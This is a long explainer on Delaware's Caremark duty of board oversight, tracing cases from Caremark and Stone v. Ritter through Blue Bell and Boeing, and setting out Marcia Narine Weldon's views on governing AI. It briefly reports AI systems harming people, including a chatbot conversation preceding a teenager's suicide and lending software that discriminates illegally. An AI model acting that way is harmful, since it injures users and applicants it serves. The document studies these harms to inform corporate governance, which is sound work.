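# Marcia Narine Weldon on Board Oversight of AI Risk and the Caremark Duty

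## The duty of directors to oversee a company, 1996 to 2023

Marcia Narine Weldon teaches compliance and corporate governance at the University of Miami School of Law and was formerly deputy general counsel and chief compliance officer of a Fortune 500 company. She writes and speaks about how boards of directors should oversee artificial intelligence. A rule of Delaware law called the Caremark duty largely determines how much of that oversight the law requires and when directors who neglect it might have to pay damages. Under this rule, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring the company, and they must respond to the information it produces.

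Most large American public companies are incorporated in Delaware, and American courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to directors' duties. Directors owe the company a duty of care, to inform themselves and deliberate before they act, and a duty of loyalty, to put its interests ahead of their own. Under the business judgment rule, judges seldom second-guess a decision that directors reached honestly and by a sensible process. The case is harder when directors made no decision because they never heard about the problem.

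### Caremark and Stone

Caremark International was a health care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches. Federal law barred it from paying doctors to refer Medicare or Medicaid patients, but it had consulting and research contracts with doctors who prescribed its products to those patients. After a four-year investigation, the company pleaded guilty to one count of mail fraud. It paid a total of about $250 million to public and private parties. Shareholders meanwhile brought a derivative suit, which is a suit on the company's behalf, to make the directors repay the losses.

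The leading statement of the oversight duty comes from a case that settled before trial and that the directors would very probably have won. William Allen, the chief judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, had only to decide whether the settlement was fair. It consisted mostly of promises about compliance, including a new board committee that would meet at least four times a year. In *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, Allen (1996) called the benefits "very modest" and the claims "extremely weak", and approved the settlement.

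Allen first had to deal with *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers*, a 1963 decision in which the Delaware Supreme Court had said that directors with no cause for suspicion need not run "a corporate system of espionage". On Allen's narrower reading, directors may trust their employees until they have reason not to, but they still need a regular way of learning what happens in the company, because a board cannot supervise without timely information. Federal sentencing guidelines of 1991 had also given companies a strong financial reason to run compliance programs, and Allen thought that no rational director acting in good faith could ignore them. Directors must therefore try in good faith to ensure that the company has a reporting system, meaning the committees, schedules, reports and escalation rules through which information about a risk reaches the board.

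Allen let boards use their own business judgment to decide how detailed the reporting system should be. Directors would be liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as making no attempt to set up a reporting system. Allen conceded that this was a high bar but argued that a lower one would deter qualified people from serving on boards.

This scheme had a gap because Allen treated oversight as part of the duty of care. Delaware lets a company write an exculpation clause into its charter, which frees directors from paying damages for carelessness. Caremark had such a clause, and its directors argued that it would have ended the suit. If failing to monitor were only a kind of carelessness, a company could use its charter to protect directors from paying damages for it.

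The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the Caremark standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (Holland, 2006). AmSouth, a bank with about 600 branches, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties, mainly because employees failed to file the reports on suspicious transactions that federal law requires. Two men had used custodial accounts at the bank to run a Ponzi scheme with more than forty victims. The shareholders who sued conceded that no red flag, meaning a warning of lawbreaking or serious harm, had reached the directors. They argued that the board had never set up a system for reporting red flags to it.

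Holland set out two ways directors can be liable. They may utterly fail to put any reporting system in place, or they may have a system but consciously fail to monitor it, and so keep themselves from learning of problems that need their attention. In either case, the plaintiff must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their duty. Holland reasoned that a director who knowingly abandons the job is disloyal to the company, even if the director gains nothing by it. Oversight claims therefore fall under the duty of loyalty, and an exculpation clause cannot block them, since Delaware does not allow companies to excuse disloyalty or bad faith.

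This matters most early in a lawsuit. The claim in a derivative suit belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether the company sues anyone. A shareholder who wants to sue without the board's approval must plead specific facts that give reason to doubt the directors' ability to judge the matter impartially, and must do so before the other side has to hand over evidence in discovery. One way is to show that the directors face a substantial likelihood of personal liability. If their alleged fault is mere carelessness and the charter excuses it, they face no such likelihood, and the judge dismisses the case. Treating oversight as part of the duty of loyalty kept the claim available in principle, but it required plaintiffs to plead a guilty state of mind.

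The Stones could not do this, because their own complaint included a report by the accounting firm KPMG, which had reviewed AmSouth's compliance program. The report described a compliance department of nineteen professionals, a responsible officer who briefed the board every year and a board committee that reviewed the program every quarter. The program had failed to stop the violations, but it existed, and Holland refused to let the plaintiffs "equate a bad outcome with bad faith".

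### Blue Bell

For more than a decade afterwards, plaintiffs mostly lost. Judges dismissed oversight claims against the directors of Citigroup, which had lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages, and of General Motors, whose customers had died. Each company had some system for reporting risk to the board, and it was not enough for plaintiffs to argue that the system should have been better.

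A case involving Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, changed the pattern. In 2015 listeria from its plants killed three people. The company recalled every product, shut all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce. It then ran so short of cash that it accepted an investment that diluted its shareholders. One shareholder, Jack Marchand, used his right to inspect company records to obtain the board's minutes.

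In Marchand, the court compared the board's minutes with what management knew. Inspectors had repeatedly cited Blue Bell's plants since 2009 for faults that included condensation dripping into ice cream cartons. The company had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. The 2014 minutes contain no report on any of this, only a remark in September that an outside sanitation audit "went well". The board met on February 19, 2015, days after Texas health officials had told the company of positive samples, and again did not discuss listeria. It first did so six days later, after a limited recall had begun.

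The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit. Blue Bell had sanitation manuals, outside audits and regular reports from managers on operations, so the court thought Marchand was challenging how well the controls worked, which Caremark does not allow. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019) reversed for a unanimous Supreme Court. According to the complaint, Blue Bell's board had no committee responsible for food safety, no regular time on its agenda for the subject, and no rule requiring managers to send it safety reports. Strine reasoned that following food regulations showed that managers did their routine work but was not evidence of what the board did. He added that Caremark would be "a chimera" if discussing operations with the board were enough, because managers do that at nearly every board meeting of every company.

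Strine called food safety "mission critical" for a company that makes essentially one product, and lawyers have since used the phrase for any risk so central to the business that courts expect the board itself to monitor it. The opinion gives directors wide discretion over the design of an oversight system but requires them to try to have one. It also gives board minutes great weight as evidence, since a board that discussed safety but kept no record of it may look, at the pleading stage, like a board that never discussed it.

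In *Marchand*, the Supreme Court held that the plaintiff was "entitled to discovery to prove out his claim". It took the facts from the complaint and the documents behind it, and drew every reasonable inference in his favor, as judges must at that stage. It did not find the directors liable, although some commentary says it did.

Marchand died in 2022, and his estate took over the suit. Blue Bell had meanwhile set up a special litigation committee, a group that investigates a derivative claim and decides what the company should do with it. In 2024 the committee handed the case back to the estate, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability*. The company then argued that a $60 million settlement from 2020 had already released the claims. *Blue Bell Settles Investor Lawsuit for $60M* (Pusey, 2020) reports that this money settled a separate suit by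 investors in the limited partnership that makes the ice cream. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook rejected the company's argument in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Set to Face Persistent Outbreak Claims in Delaware* (2025).

The trial, the first ever on a Caremark claim, ran from February to late March 2026 and ended without a decision on the directors' liability. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called a win for the directors "highly probable", though their testimony about the company's reporting had raised concerns for the court.

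The oversight duty dates from 1996, but it took thirty years for a case to be tried, partly because judges dismiss most of these suits and the rest tend to settle. A case against Mark Zuckerberg and other leaders of Meta over the Cambridge Analytica affair settled on the second day of trial in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *This Week in Chancery Court*. Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) reports that insurers have often paid for such settlements, but not at Blue Bell. Because so few cases are tried, nearly everything courts have said about oversight concerns whether a complaint may go forward. Such rulings are weaker authority than a finding of liability, but they still worry directors, because a plaintiff who survives dismissal gets discovery and a much better bargaining position.

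### Ignored warnings, and the duty of officers

The board in *Marchand* had no system for monitoring a central risk. Within four months, the Court of Chancery declined to dismiss a Caremark claim against the board of Clovis, which did have one. Walsh and Mozal (2019) noted in *Observations on Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* that this was the first Caremark claim to survive dismissal since *Marchand*. In Clovis's trial of Roci, a lung cancer drug it was developing, the protocol allowed researchers to count a patient's tumor as having shrunk only after a second scan confirmed it. Clovis, in a race against a competing drug, published unconfirmed results even though it knew that the Food and Drug Administration would not accept them, according to the summary in Open Casebook's *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2024).

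According to *Directors may face oversight liability* (Reynolds, 2019), the shareholders alleged that the directors received reports showing the problem and did nothing, and that Clovis lost $1 billion in value once the market found out. Vice Chancellor Joseph Slights rejected the claim that the company had no reporting system but accepted, at the pleading stage, that its board had consciously ignored red flags. He read *Marchand* to mean that a board must be especially rigorous when outside regulation governs the company's most critical operations.

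In the Boeing case of 2021, the plaintiffs succeeded on both routes. Two 737 MAX airliners had crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn found it reasonable to infer that Boeing's board had no committee charged with aircraft safety, did not regularly discuss it and had no rule for bringing safety concerns up to the board. The first crash was a red flag, and on the facts alleged, the directors treated it mainly as a public relations problem. They settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, and admitted no wrongdoing. The Court of Chancery dismissed a later suit over the door plug that blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, as Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight* reports.

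Until 2023 these cases were almost entirely about directors. In January 2023 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster ruled that corporate officers also owe a duty of oversight. Shareholders of McDonald's had sued David Fairhurst, the company's former global head of human resources, alleging that he ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and committed harassment himself. Laster reasoned that officers owe the company the same basic duties as directors and usually have more direct knowledge of the facts. An officer's duty normally covers only that officer's own area, so a head of human resources must watch for trouble among staff and report it upward, while a chief executive's duty covers the whole company. Officers, like directors, are liable only if they acted in bad faith. About five weeks later Laster dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors, who had responded to the warnings,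 if imperfectly. The claim against Fairhurst then failed on procedural grounds, but the ruling on officers still stands as precedent.

### Breaking the law and running a risk

Blue Bell, Clovis and Boeing all sold products under close safety regulation. Data breaches tested whether the duty extends to serious harm when the company has broken no law. Marriott bought the hotel group Starwood in 2016 and discovered two years later that hackers had been inside Starwood's reservation system since 2014, with access to the records of as many as 500 million guests. In *Firemen's Retirement System of St. Louis v. Sorenson* (2021), Vice Chancellor Lori Will accepted that boards should monitor cybersecurity risk but dismissed the suit. Marriott's directors had received regular briefings on cybersecurity. The plaintiffs pointed to security that fell short of the payment card industry's standards, but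 those are private rules, and failing to meet them is different from knowingly letting the company violate a statute or regulation.

SolarWinds had a weaker record. Hackers slipped malicious code into one of its software updates, which as many as 18,000 customers may have installed. In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), the plaintiffs alleged that the full board had heard no report on cybersecurity for more than two years before the attack, although security was vital to a company selling this kind of software. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock was unimpressed by this but did not think it amounted to bad faith. Two board committees were responsible for cybersecurity, and one had received a briefing on it. The plaintiffs also had not identified any law that SolarWinds broke, and Glasscock regarded exposure to criminal attacks as a business risk. He dismissed the case,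 and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in 2023.

Courts treat legal and business risk differently because directors have no discretion to let a company break the law, however profitable that might be, whereas shareholders invest so that the company will take business risks. A judge who penalized risks that turned out badly would be reviewing business decisions with hindsight. Yet the line is less clear than the outcomes of the cases suggest. Allen wrote that the board's reporting system should cover business performance as well as legal compliance, though his discussion of liability mentioned only losses from "non-compliance with applicable legal standards". Glasscock left open whether neglect of a business risk could support a claim. No Delaware court had yet upheld a complaint on that basis alone, and a plaintiff would have to show something close to deliberate indifference.

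## Weldon on AI, compliance and boards, 2023 to 2026

Before she taught, Weldon spent several years at Ryder, a publicly traded truck rental and logistics company, as deputy general counsel, head of global compliance and chief privacy officer. According to CALI's *Author of the Week*, she also oversaw business ethics, environmental compliance, labor law and enterprise risk management, the practice of listing a company's risks together and ranking them. People in such jobs prepare much of what a board hears about legal risk, so Weldon has seen board reporting from management's side.

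In May 2011 she testified before the House Financial Services Committee about the unintended effects of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, on corporate compliance programs. A year later the Secretary of Labor appointed her to a federal advisory committee on whistleblower protection. She said in the University of Miami's *Professor Marcia Narine Weldon* (2019) that she had enjoyed teaching Ryder's executives and managers about the law and decided to become a professor. She became a regular contributor to the Business Law Professor Blog.

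Working inside a company changed how she gave advice. In Law Insider's *Legal Education, Evolved*, a podcast interview from around mid-2025, she recalled that her clients at a law firm were usually in so much trouble that they did whatever she told them. Her in-house colleagues wanted to know why they had to comply, whether anyone would get arrested and what the business issue was. She now tells her students that business people do not care about the details of a case and a lawyer should quickly explain what went wrong and how to fix it.

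That is sensible advice for anyone briefing a board, because boards have little time. It is also risky, since the only remark about food safety in Blue Bell's 2014 minutes was short and reassuring.

### Regulation, and decisions made without it

In 2024 Weldon published "Establishing a Future-Proof Framework for AI Regulation: Balancing Ethics, Transparency, and Innovation" with Gabrielle Thomas and Lauren Skidmore. It appeared in *Transactions: The Tennessee Journal of Business Law*, according to the University of Miami's *Focus on Faculty* (2025). The article addresses the rules governments should make for AI rather than the duty directors owe their company, but the two are connected. Judges have been most willing to let oversight claims proceed when the company was closely regulated, so every new AI law adds to the rules that directors must try to make the company follow.

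In April 2025 Weldon appeared on the law school's podcast, *The Explainer*, to discuss the fight for control of OpenAI between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who were suing each other at the time. The University of Miami's *Marcia Narine Weldon discusses the fight for control of OpenAI* describes the episode as covering the issues behind the dispute, and it predicts that the outcome will affect the whole industry. The school wrote this description, which does not attribute any view of the merits to Weldon.

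Her next project moved from governments to company leaders. By July 2025 she had a research grant for an article on ethical leadership at a time of deregulation and geopolitical uncertainty, tentatively titled "Neuroscience, Behavioral Economics, and AI". Behavioral economics studies how people actually make choices, including their predictable mistakes. According to the University of Miami's *When human decision-making meets a perfect storm*, the research examines how limited attention and memory, gaps in regulation and cultural norms shape decisions, especially where legal safeguards are weak or absent. Weldon wants it to guide board members, other leaders, policymakers and educators.

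She has developed the ideas with Tiffany Archer, a lawyer and former chief compliance officer who now works at Eunomia Risk Advisory. In 2025 they spoke together at compliance conferences in Boston, Washington, São Paulo and Accra, and they are writing a book meant to turn the research into practical guidance. One theme of the talks was that an older management description of the world as volatile, uncertain, complex and ambiguous no longer captures what leaders face. At the Accra forum, Weldon said that the United States was no longer the world's compliance police officer and that African leaders had room to shape global standards.

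If Weldon is right that leaders increasingly work without legal safeguards, the Caremark duty will help less than its reputation suggests. When a legislature repeals a rule about AI, or never passes one, shareholders have more trouble showing that directors knowingly let the company break the law, and a business risk alone has not yet been enough for a claim to succeed. The harm to customers or workers may be just as great. Much then depends on the directors' own judgment, which Weldon and Archer are studying.

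In the interview, Weldon applied this research to how companies respond to failure. They usually conduct a root cause analysis, an inquiry into what went wrong and why. In her view, this puts people on the defensive from the start, and they learn less from it if they expect blame. She also said that information now arrives so fast that people can hardly keep up, and that some fail because they are afraid to ask a question and so do nothing. She studies behavioral economics and neuroscience partly to learn what motivates people, so that she can design incentives that work.

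### "Optical ethics by design"

Weldon made her most direct criticism of how companies govern AI in the same interview. Many companies promise "privacy by design", meaning they build privacy protections into a product from the beginning. With AI, Weldon said, "we have optical ethics by design". Lawyers draft a policy and run the training, and the company announces that there is a human in the loop, meaning a person checks or approves what the AI system does. The company then considers the matter settled, although "people don't even really know what that means".

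She asked several questions that a policy on paper leaves open:

- How does the company audit and monitor what its policy requires?
- What incentives do employees have to use AI, or to avoid it?
- Who asks how the algorithms were trained and how they have changed?
- Who will say "we have to stop here, regardless of the potential profit"?

She also wanted companies to ask much earlier who might get hurt and who has been left out of the discussion. As an example of asking too late, she cited a teenager who died by suicide after talking with a chatbot. In her experience, lawyers also tend to be brought in late, because business people make the plan and then ask the lawyers to write it up. She had spoken to in-house lawyers at well-known corporations who were aware of "some AI governance thing over here" but had no part in it.

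A board could do badly on most of these questions and still satisfy the Caremark duty. AmSouth's compliance program protected its directors in *Stone v. Ritter* even though it had failed, because the court was looking for a good-faith effort by the directors. Weldon asks whether the effort works. A company with an AI policy, a training course and a regular item on the board's agenda would look respectable in a Delaware court, though Weldon might still call its efforts optical.

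The two standards differ less once directors learn that a safeguard is only for show. Suppose a lender's AI system recommends which applications to refuse, and an internal audit finds that the employees assigned to review the refusals approve nearly all of them within seconds. If the audit also suggests that the system discriminates illegally, directors who read it have received a red flag. If they then do nothing, a plaintiff could argue that they ignored it in bad faith. The audits Weldon asks for would make the company safer, but they would also make it harder for directors to say they did not know.

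Some of her concerns fall outside the Caremark duty. She imagined a client that could use an excellent AI tool to cut 90 percent of its workforce. This might be lawful and make perfect business sense, she said, but a lawyer should at least ask whether the client has thought about the ethics. If the client has and wants to go ahead, "that's the client's decision". This is mostly consistent with Delaware law, since the business judgment rule leaves such choices to the board, but the law does not require anyone to raise the ethical question first.

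Weldon also asked whether investors, governments and consumers really hold companies accountable for their environmental and social commitments. Her question was about companies, and she did not go on to say when a director should be liable for harm that an AI system causes.

### Synthetic employees and the route to the board

In 2025 the law school announced that Weldon would speak that fall about how employment law and leadership must change as AI agents enter the workplace. AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. She discussed a similar subject in *Synthetic Employees in the Future of Work*, a New York City Bar Association podcast episode released on February 12, 2026. "Synthetic employees" are AI-driven workers that a company brings into its organization. Carl Hahn of the law firm Steptoe led the discussion, and the other guests were Geoffrey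 Schaefer of the defense and technology contractor Leidos and Ramsey Brown of the company Mission Control.

The panel discussed degrees of AI autonomy, employment law, the difficulty of coordinating such workers and the indirect consequences of using many of them. The New York City Bar Association reports that the panel stressed robust governance frameworks and "multi-stakeholder committees", presumably committees drawn from several parts of the company. The description covers the whole panel, so it does not show which recommendations came from Weldon. It mentions legal and compliance implications in general terms and includes no position on directors' liability.

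Committees of this kind are useful because one AI system can raise problems that no single department would see in full. An agent that handles customer complaints, for example, might raise privacy, employment and consumer law problems at the same time. For the Caremark duty, however, it matters whether the committee reports to the board. Blue Bell's managers had their own safety controls, but those did not protect the board from a suit. An AI committee made up of managers could leave a board in the same position if there is no rule on what the committee must report to the board and when.

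Weldon's questions about auditing and monitoring imply that someone must receive the answers, but they do not specify a board committee, a schedule or a threshold for reporting incidents to directors. Her remarks are more useful on an earlier stage, when an employee notices that something is wrong. She said that junior lawyers often avoid drawing attention to themselves because they fear looking stupid or losing their jobs. She recommended making it safe to ask questions very early on and treating mistakes as a way to learn. The host, Electra Japonas, described start-ups that did this with a set method for reviewing failures without assigning blame.

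The same fear could affect reports about AI. An employee who doubts a tool that the chief executive has publicly praised has good reason to stay quiet. The board may have a committee, a schedule and a well-designed incident-reporting form, and still hear nothing. The directors would not normally be liable, since they would have tried in good faith to stay informed, but their reporting system would be much less useful. A lawyer who only checks that the system exists would probably miss the problem.

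Weldon compares AI to a junior associate. She said a firm should not give AI tasks that it would not trust a first-year lawyer to do without supervision. She worries about hallucinations, the false statements that AI systems sometimes present as fact, but also that AI has become good enough in some areas for its work to look complete when it is not. Colleagues or clients have brought her contracts that they wrote with ChatGPT to save her time, and she has needed three hours to fix one.

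This comparison works well for managers, who can read the work and correct it. Directors cannot do that, because they meet only a few times a year and an AI agent may complete thousands of tasks between meetings. They can instead check how well the supervision works by asking how often reviewers overrule the system, how many errors get past them, and whether anyone has the authority to shut it off. Directors would learn more from a report on those points than from a statement that a human is in the loop.

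### What directors need to know, and whom they may trust

Weldon thinks experience determines whether AI helps people or misleads them. Senior lawyers who know how a deal works in practice can find it indispensable, while beginners are likely to rely on it too much. Someone who doesn't know the right questions to ask, she said, is "going to think the output is much better than it is". She was talking about lawyers, but the point also applies to directors, because most of what they know about a company's AI comes from presentations by the managers who chose it.

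Other writers have argued more explicitly for educating directors. Kappagoda (2025), in *Board Governance of AI and Emerging Technologies*, argued that directors must be proficient in AI if the board is to be vigilant and effective. New technology might give a company a competitive advantage, but its harms might cancel the benefit. Kappagoda's examples of risk include discrimination by AI systems used in areas such as employment, health care, housing and insurance.

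Expecting directors to be "proficient" in AI may be asking too much. The law firm Akerman notes in *Operational AI Washing* that the Caremark duty does not require directors to become engineers or data scientists. The firm is more concerned that companies will exaggerate what their AI can do. If board papers show that the company has deployed less AI than it tells the public, and the directors let the public statements stand, shareholders may sue them. Directors can notice this discrepancy without technical training by routinely comparing the board papers with the public statements.

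A board might instead recruit one director who is an expert in AI. Morrison's *Director AI Expertise Considerations & Alternatives* (April 2026) summarizes a memo by the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton that gives several reasons for caution. Few people have both deep knowledge of AI and the qualifications to sit on a public company's board, and many who have both also have ties to AI companies or investments that could create conflicts of interest. AI is also central to only a small share of companies. The other directors might defer to the expert and stop asking questions. Morrison added that an expert in a fast-changing field must keep working in it to stay current. The memo recommends at least basic AI literacy for every director, supported by continuing education and regular reports from management.

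The main legal answer to calls for more expertise on boards is section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law. It protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information and opinions from its officers, employees and board committees. They may also rely on an outside adviser if the company chose that adviser with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the adviser's expertise. Directors have always overseen work they could not do themselves, such as a drug company's clinical trials. Under section 141(e), a bank's board does not have to understand the mathematics of the bank's fraud detection system.

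This protection covers reliance on a report, so it is of little use to a board that never asked for one. It also requires good faith, which directors lack if they know the report is wrong. On its law blog, the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2026) adds that reliance must be informed and that directors must reassess it periodically. A board that adopts an AI system, delegates all oversight of it and never asks again whether that is still reasonable may have little protection. According to the same post, courts do not have to evaluate algorithms, only whether directors made a genuine effort to supervise the system they rely on.

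The strongest legal argument for directors having some AI literacy is that AI systems need to be reassessed. A vendor's test results may be of little use after the system is updated or the company starts using it for a new purpose. A director who doesn't know this has no reason to ask for new tests. But such ignorance is usually carelessness at worst, which an exculpation clause covers. The main reason to educate directors is therefore that they might prevent harm, which is a much stronger reason than protecting them from damages.

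Section 141(e) also concerns reliance on people. It lists officers, employees, committees and other persons, and an AI system is none of these. A director who asks a chatbot to summarize 400 pages of board papers, and misses a warning that the summary left out, could not easily claim to have relied on an expert. The director would have a better argument if an officer had checked the summary and presented it to the board. Weldon's rule for junior associates would lead to the same practice, since it requires an experienced person to review the work before anyone relies on it.

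## When harm from AI could make directors liable: the law in 2025 and 2026

No Delaware court appears to have ruled on a Caremark claim about AI by early December 2026. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), three lawyers at WilmerHale, wrote in May in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that none had, and no such ruling has come to light since. The claim that poor oversight of AI exposes directors to personal liability is therefore a prediction, based mostly on cases about food, aircraft and bad investments.

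The prediction holds only for a fairly narrow set of facts. Directors face a real risk of liability if they know an AI system is breaking the law and leave it running. They are also at risk if they never tried to learn whether a system central to the business complies with the law. They probably aren't liable merely because an AI system does a lot of damage.

### How AI could lead to a claim

A company's use of AI can violate laws that aren't specifically about AI. A bank whose software turns down borrowers because of their race violates the same lending laws as a bank whose staff do it. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025), Leo Strine, the former chief justice who wrote *Marchand*, lists questions for boards, including how the company uses AI to set prices and whether it collects more personal information than it needs and sells it. Depending on the answers, the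 company may be breaking privacy or consumer protection law.

This makes oversight claims about AI more promising than those about cybersecurity have been. In the Marriott and SolarWinds cybersecurity cases, shareholders could not name a law that the company had broken. When a lender's AI illegally refuses a loan, the lender itself has broken the law, and there is no outside criminal to blame.

AI can also be a mission-critical risk. Pierluigi Matera, a visiting professor of corporate law at Boston University, gives examples in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026). Banks use machine learning to detect money laundering, and technology companies use automated systems to meet their legal duties on data protection and content moderation. If Blue Bell's board needed a way to hear about listeria, a bank's board presumably needs a way to hear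 about its payment-screening system. The same reasoning would not apply to a chatbot that helps an ice cream maker's staff write emails.

Since 2023, the Court of Chancery has dismissed claims against several boards but let others proceed where the complaint gave specific facts about ignored red flags, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026). In January 2026, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick refused to dismiss claims that directors and an officer of eXp World Holdings had failed to respond to allegations of sexual misconduct, Hanley reports in *Chancery Court*.

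In September 2025 the court also let a claim go forward against the former directors of Teligent, a bankrupt drug maker, alleging that the board had no proper reporting system. Sidley (2026) notes that the court dismissed the claim that these directors had ignored red flags, but allowed similar claims against two officers based on internal communications. Neither case was about AI, though harm from AI could easily produce the same facts.

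### Two dismissals in 2026

B. Riley Financial, an investment bank, put hundreds of millions of dollars into a 2023 deal to take Franchise Group private. The Securities and Exchange Commission later linked Brian Kahn, who led Franchise Group, to an alleged fraud at another firm, Prophecy Asset Management. B. Riley wrote off about $490 million. Vice Chancellor Lori Will dismissed a suit against B. Riley's directors in *Marchner v. Riley*, decided on March 30, 2026 (the cover page says 2025).

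The shareholder argued that directors "should have recognized" that they were relying on outdated financial projections. Will answered that a plaintiff must plead facts showing directors actually knew of misconduct and consciously failed to act. An auditor had found weaknesses in how B. Riley reviewed its valuations, but the company had an active audit committee and outside advisers, so it did have an oversight system, even if a flawed one. The supposed red flags were about credit and valuation, which are business risks. B. Riley's charter also had an exculpation clause, so carelessness could not support the suit.

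If judges apply this reasoning to AI, plaintiffs will need to do more than argue that directors should have realized a model was biased. Will also held that B. Riley's directors had no duty to monitor compliance inside a separate company, but I doubt this would do much for companies that buy their AI from a vendor. B. Riley did not commit Prophecy's alleged fraud, whereas an employer that rejects applicants with a vendor's software is making its own hiring decisions.

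The second case involved Boeing, whose board had a much better record this time than in 2021. The panel, or door plug, that blew off the Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024 was missing four bolts. Workers had removed them to repair rivets, then failed to put them back or record the removal. By then the board discussed safety at every meeting. Its Aerospace Safety Committee, which Boeing created under the settlement of the first suit, met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024.

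The shareholders used all this reporting against the directors. In a complaint with 95 pages on updates about inexperienced workers, defective parts, debris left inside aircraft and other problems, they treated nearly every update as a red flag. Morgan Zurn, who had let the first suit proceed, dismissed this one in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026). Zurn worried that the shareholders' theory would turn thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". Zurn wrote that the updates were at most "yellow flags", because a red flag must make the need to act so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty, and must point to the kind of failure that later happened.

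Director liability is hard to establish. According to one report to the directors, employees were still wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete, and management's efforts had brought no meaningful improvement. Zurn did not count the report as a red flag, because management was working on the problem and the report did not say that the board needed to act. Other reports mentioned letters of investigation from the Federal Aviation Administration, but the shareholders could not show that the directors knew what the letters were about.

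After *Boeing*, directors are probably safe if they simply note a report that the company's hiring software makes as many errors as last year and that engineers are retraining it. That is reasonable up to a point, since managers will stop writing candid reports if every one becomes evidence in a lawsuit. But it also means that a vague report protects directors better than a precise one. "Regulators have asked about our AI" is much less useful to a plaintiff than a letter naming the system and the statute.

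The shareholders also argued that Boeing's board had set production targets the company could not meet safely or legally. Such claims can succeed if a company's leaders knowingly break the law for profit, as the leaders of the coal company Massey Energy allegedly did with mine safety laws. Zurn saw Boeing's targets as ordinary business decisions. Courts would probably treat a deadline for introducing AI the same way, unless directors knew that meeting it required breaking the law.

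Both companies did worse in federal court, where investors sued over what the companies had told them. One judge refused to dismiss a securities suit against Boeing, and another largely refused to dismiss one against B. Riley. AI cases may follow this pattern. A headline on CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page in October 2026 reported a surge in AI-related securities suits. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026), McCormick's ruling in a Delaware fraud case signaled that companies and individuals could be liable if they attract investment by presenting AI as a working product when it is not. For now, lawsuits seem more likely to arise from what a company says about its AI than from how its board oversees it.

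### When the monitor is also an AI

At Boeing, people told the board about problems. Many companies now use AI for part of that work, to look for odd transactions, watch for network intruders and filter employees' complaints. Matera worries that these systems determine which problems directors hear about.

He argues that the legal standard stays the same. If a monitoring system misses a fraud, the directors never received a warning, so they have not consciously ignored one. Treating the miss as bad faith would turn the Caremark duty into a rule against carelessness. The directors must still have made a good-faith effort to have the system tested and supervised.

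In *Algorithmic Oversight*, Matera describes what this usually requires. The board should know where the company relies on AI to control its risks and why it matters there. Someone in management should be clearly responsible for the system, and the board or a committee should get regular reports on its performance and limits. Employees also need a reliable way to bring anomalies to the board.

Matera adds that directors may receive "second-order red flags", which are signs that the monitoring system itself is failing. One is model drift, when a system gets worse because the world no longer resembles the data it learned from. Another is a number of alerts that falls or stays flat for no clear reason. A third is a mismatch with outside evidence, such as whistleblowers reporting misconduct that the system never found. Directors can check for this mismatch without technical skill if managers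 show them the numbers of alerts and complaints side by side.

Matera is right about the standard, but *Stone v. Ritter* does not support him. He describes it as a case in which liability depended on a failure to respond to repeated violations. The directors won, and no red flag had reached them. *Boeing*, which came five months after his post, also makes second-order red flags harder to use. If a fraud detector has drifted and engineers are repairing it, a judge may well consider the drift a yellow flag. A plaintiff would have a stronger case with proof that directors knew the detector was missing illegal transactions and did nothing.

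Officers may be at greater risk of liability than directors because they work more closely with these systems. A chief compliance officer who learns that the monitor is failing and deliberately hides the failure from the board could face a claim under the *McDonald's* ruling, even if the directors knew nothing.

Strine wants directors to look at important AI systems for themselves. At a bank, for example, managers would show the board how the lending software works for both loan officers and customers. He also thinks companies give their audit committees too much to do. He would have a separate committee monitor the legal risks and possible harm to others that arise from the company's main business.

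The law does not go that far. Will accepted an audit committee as suitable oversight for B. Riley, but B. Riley is a financial firm whose risks were financial. A hospital chain that assigned patient safety to its audit committee might find it harder to show that its oversight was suitable.

Strine would be much tougher on companies. He leans toward making them pay at first for harm their AI causes, even without proof of fault, and says ignorance of how the AI works should be "the exact opposite of a defense". But under Delaware law, ignorance can protect directors, because someone who honestly did not know about a violation has not ignored it in bad faith. These rules could work together, with the company compensating victims and directors paying only for what they knowingly allowed.

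"What Should Caremark Encompass?", a January 2026 essay by the law professor Claire Hill for CLS Blue Sky Blog, considers how far the duty should extend. It begins with directors' liability for failing to oversee compliance. The scope of the duty matters for AI because much of the harm AI does may break no law. If a chatbot gave customers terrible but lawful advice, the company could lose most of its business, and Delaware judges would probably call that a business risk.

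### What shareholders can find out

Until they get discovery, shareholders depend heavily on the company's own records. In the Boeing case, Zurn ruled in 2025 that the plaintiffs had to build their complaint from records they had inspected, according to *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* (Today's General Counsel, 2025).

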